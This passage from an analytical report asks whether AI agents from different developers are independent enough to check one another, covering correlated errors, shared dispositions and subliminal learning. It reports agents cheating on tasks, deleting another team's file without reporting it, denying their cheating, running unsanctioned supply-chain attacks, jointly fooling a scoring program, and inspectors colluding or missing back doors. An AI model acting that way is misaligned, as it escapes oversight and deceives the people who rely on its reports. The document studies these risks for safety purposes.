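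Competition authorities have examined these arrangements mainly for their effect on prices and rivals. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had received some consultation or control rights, and that the developers had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' services. The partnerships could also give the cloud companies technical information that others could not get.

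Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger. It concluded that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. Under that reasoning, a market-share table would list the two companies separately, even though Microsoft can influence OpenAI's decisions.

In July 2025 the same authority found that competition in British cloud services was not working well. Amazon and Microsoft each had between 30% and 40% of the market, and fewer than 1% of customers switched supplier each year. Those two shares alone put the index at 1,800 or more, compared with 1,410 worldwide. A British business that bought agents from several developers to guard against collusion could therefore easily end up running them all on one company's servers.

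## How alike models from different developers are

Calculating an effective number of developers means counting each developer's agents as a separate population. But a market with six equal developers may contain fewer than six independent populations if models from different developers tend to make the same choices, or more than six if one developer sells several models that behave quite differently.

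*Monoculture* is when nominally separate systems behave alike because they share data, methods or components. Farmers use the word for growing a single crop, which leaves every field open to the same disease. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan applied it to algorithms in 2021. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises their result as showing that society can be worse off when many organisations adopt the same algorithm, even if it is better than every alternative they have, because they all make the same mistakes. In 2022 Rishi Bommasani and colleagues described outcome homogenization, in which the same people get the same decision from systems run by separate organisations. They suspected that shared components, such as training data or an underlying model, caused it.

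In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated the effect of shared errors on hiring. Each of 20 firms interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of the applicants without interviews were presumably unsuitable for the job, so shared mistakes do not explain the whole difference.

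### Errors, outputs and dispositions

Models can resemble one another in at least three ways. They can get the same questions wrong, and they can give similar answers to a question that has many good ones. They can also share *dispositions*, or tendencies to act in a certain way, such as cheating on a test or joining a cartel.

Only dispositions directly affect whether agents are willing to collude. Two models could make the same mistakes on legal questions and write the same advertisements, yet one might report a proposed cartel while the other joins it. Similar errors and outputs matter mainly because they help agents predict each other, and Yudkowsky's argument depends on such prediction. For example, two sellers that both regard $2 as the obvious price can settle on it without communicating. Similar errors also weaken inspection even when no agents collude, since five inspectors that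 overlook the same kind of back door are little better than one.

### The same errors

Kim and colleagues used published answers from two leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, which covered 71 models, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten possible answers, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

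Models from the same developer were only slightly more likely to make the same mistakes. After adjusting for accuracy and other features, when two models both got a question wrong, those from the same company gave the same answer about 2 percentage points more often on Helm and 7 points more often on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where more accurate models were more likely to share their mistakes. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public statement links the two. Such close agreement suggests an undisclosed connection, so some models from different developers may share components.

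Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The basic score compares the agreement beyond this chance level with the most that is possible:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

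A score of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 means they always agree. The full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in its own group. They found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

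This is some evidence that AI systems will find one another easier to predict as they improve. But in the argument for logical decision theory, better reasoners converge on the best action, which would not explain why AI systems also converge on wrong answers. Shared training seems a more natural explanation.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark other models' written answers as right or wrong. The markers gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. An inspector model could therefore approve wrong answers from another developer's agent simply because the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

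More recent tests used stronger models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and three Gemini models to choose the better of two responses. On one dataset, the errors of leading models from different developers had an average correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 among the three Gemini models. GPT, Claude and Grok were the most alike, with a correlation of 0.56.

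These correlations can be turned into an effective number of judges, much like the effective number of developers. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, it is

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*].

GPT, Claude and Grok therefore provide only as much information as 1.4 independent judges. If the correlation *ρ* stays the same, adding more judges cannot raise this effective number above 1/*ρ*. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models. At that correlation, the limit is about 2.6 independent judges.

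Mixing strong and weak models helped more than mixing developers. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones. Adding five small models to the six leading ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models made many more mistakes, and the enlarged panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

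Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a less similar inspector may not help. If two inspectors accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the probability that both accept the same false claim is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

Replacing a model with one from another family can make errors less correlated without making shared mistakes rarer, because the new model may make more mistakes. Suppose two models from one family each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both will accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. If a replacement from another family lowers the correlation to 0.26 but accepts 26% of false claims, the result is still 9.8%. Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 open-weight models. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation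 by 0.10, but shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% under one method of reading the models' judgements and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% under another.

| What the study measured | Same developer or family | Different developers or families |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer on Helm, adjusted (Kim and colleagues) | 62% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer on Hugging Face, adjusted (Kim and colleagues) | 46% | 40% |
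| Correlation of errors, leading models in 2026 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Correlation of errors, open-weight models (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question how much of this agreement is surprising. All models tend to fail on hard questions, so even unrelated models will fail together more often than their average accuracy suggests. Once Jo and colleagues allowed for each question's difficulty, most of the excess agreement on the two leaderboards disappeared. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that every model gets wrong because of shared training looks the same as a hard one. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found little excess agreement, and it appeared only as they added more varied models.

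Hossain and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using the small open-weight models to measure difficulty. The correlation among the leading models then stayed the same on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. A back door that every inspecting model misses is equally dangerous whatever the reason, but the reason affects the remedy. New training data could correct a shared blind spot but might not make a hard problem easier.

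### The same outputs

Models also give similar answers when nothing requires them to agree. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended prompts, such as requests for slogans and stories, and collected 50 answers to each prompt from each model. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning, using software that turns text into numbers. Among 25 leading models, the average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%. When asked to describe a phone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

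The percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated questions, which have little in common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead used answers that express different ideas in response to the same question. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded a similarity of 0.8, the level Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. The pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Neither team collected answers from people, who might also repeat one another.

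Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time. About 80% of the answers compared time to a river. Answers on this topic are unusually uniform, and changing the prompt made them more varied. Still, the result suggests that agents from different developers could easily arrive at the same solution when a problem has one obvious answer.

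That would help agents that need to match each other, such as sellers looking for a common price, but not agents that need to differ. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* describes an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which language models kept making similar choices even when the payoffs rewarded different ones, while people learned to differ. Similarity might therefore make it harder for agents to divide a market by specialising in different products. In the market-division experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, however, pairs of identical models specialised almost as well as mixed pairs, so the obstacle may be small when agents can see each other's choices.

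### The same dispositions

Dispositions vary much more than errors do. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report. The table combines rates from the tracker's main page with rates from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

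| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest cheating rates of the 20 models tested, so the developer matters. But the three Google models in the table range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and even the two Gemini 4 models differ by more than a factor of two. A customer who knows only that an agent runs on a Google model can't predict well how likely it is to cheat.

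A model that cheats on its own tasks might still refuse to collude, so these rates are only indirect evidence. They are relevant because a disposition to cheat can give agents a reason to collude. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were working together to fool a scoring program.

Models from different developers can share a disposition even if they act on it at different rates. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it. A developer's models can also get worse. The Institute found in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra made such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Yet its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the lowest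 cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. The tests measure different behaviour, but together they suggest that a developer's record is an unreliable guide to its next model.

Two models can also misbehave at very different rates but in the same situations. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) examined how the behaviour of models from six developers varied across situations, setting aside each model's overall rate. In a test of cheating, only about 10% of the reliably measured variation was specific to the individual model, and the rest followed a pattern that the models shared. In tests of whether agents broke the policies they were supposed to follow, as much as 97% was specific to the model. These estimates depend on which models are compared, and none of the tests measured collusion. Still, a task that leads one developer's agents to cheat may well lead another developer's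 agents to do the same.

It is less clear whether a model's family predicts its behaviour. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found that sixteen models, given almost no instructions, wrote about subjects that differed systematically by family. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) asked models questions without a single correct answer and found clear differences between them, but too little evidence to attribute those differences to family or size. The pricing experiments also found large differences between models, but did not compare several models from each developer.

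### How likeness spreads

Most developers train their models on much of the same public web. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) suggests that this gives models the same gaps but not necessarily the same preferences. When Anthropic's and OpenAI's models recommended products, they tended to overlook the same lesser-known brands but chose differently among the brands they did find. The paper attributes the different choices to the later stages of training, which differ between developers.

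Developers also copy one another's training methods. Many have adopted GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek introduced. But copying a method does not necessarily make models alike. When Hossain and colleagues applied GRPO to three small models, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. People also carry methods between developers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and researchers still move between the leading companies, but it is hard to tell how much this affects the models' behaviour.

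Models can become alike more directly when one developer's model is trained on text written by another's. In 2023, researchers at Stanford made Alpaca by training Meta's Llama on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model. Developers can also do this by accident, because the web now contains a great deal of AI-written text. Jiang and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason for the similarity they found, and *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites several studies in which models' answers became less varied after training on such text.

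All these routes resemble migration in the evolutionary models, since a behaviour moves from one group to another. But a migrant in the splitting model arrives alone, whereas a developer that copies a rival's behaviour can give it to all its agents at once. This makes the two developers' agents more alike without dividing either group. If the copied behaviour is a readiness to help other agents, the agents also become kin in the sense that matters for selection, which makes a coalition between them easier to sustain.

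Training on a model's text can even pass on dispositions that a reader could not find in the text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a GPT-4.1 nano model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the numbers alone. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal in over 60% of its answers, up from 12% before this training. In another experiment, a model that had learned harmful behaviour wrote the numbers, and the researchers removed any with sinister associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers about 10% of the time.

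The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different base models, the versions from which their later training began. Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that helps explain this. If two models start with the same weights, training one to imitate the other's output on any subject also moves its weights towards the other's, provided the training step is small enough. This isn't guaranteed when the starting weights differ.

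This kind of hidden transfer is therefore a risk mainly among models from the same developer or models built on the same open-weight model. A tendency to form cartels would be unlikely to pass from Claude to GPT through lists of numbers. It could still pass through ordinary imitation if the training text contained examples of agents fixing prices, but people might find and remove those examples.

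### How many independent populations there are

When models share errors, the number of developers greatly overstates the number of independent populations. The previous section's measures of the market ranged from about 2.5 effective developers by business spending to 6.1 by requests on OpenRouter. If errors correlate at 0.42 between any two developers' models, the formula for judges reduces these figures to 1.5 and 1.9, which nearly eliminates the difference between a concentrated market and a diverse one. A correlation of 0.2, about what Hossain and colleagues found among small open-weight models, would reduce 6.1 to 3.0. These figures measure how much independent information the models provide, not the chance that they all fail together.

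The number of developers can understate or overstate the number of AI populations with distinct dispositions. Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash form two quite different populations, although Google could merge them by retiring one model and moving its customers to the other. Ten companies that adapt the same open-weight model may have little more than one population between them.

How much this matters depends on whether agents misbehave in the same cases. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon inspect a program, and each stays silent about a back door as often as it cheats in Gray Swan's test. All three will stay silent in about one in 38,000 cases if their lapses are independent, but in one in 125 if their lapses overlap as much as possible, which is no better than using GPT-6.2 Astra alone. The shared pattern of cheating that Blandfort and Pawar found suggests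 that the true rate could be much higher than one in 38,000. In the earlier coalition calculation, a shared cause similarly removed most of the benefit of having ten developers.

If collusion requires every inspector to stay silent, the risk is no higher than the chance that the most honest model stays silent, however similar the others are. But if a few agents can do the harm alone, the risk depends more on the least honest models in wide use. An existing developer can release such a model, so this risk can rise even if the number of developers stays the same.
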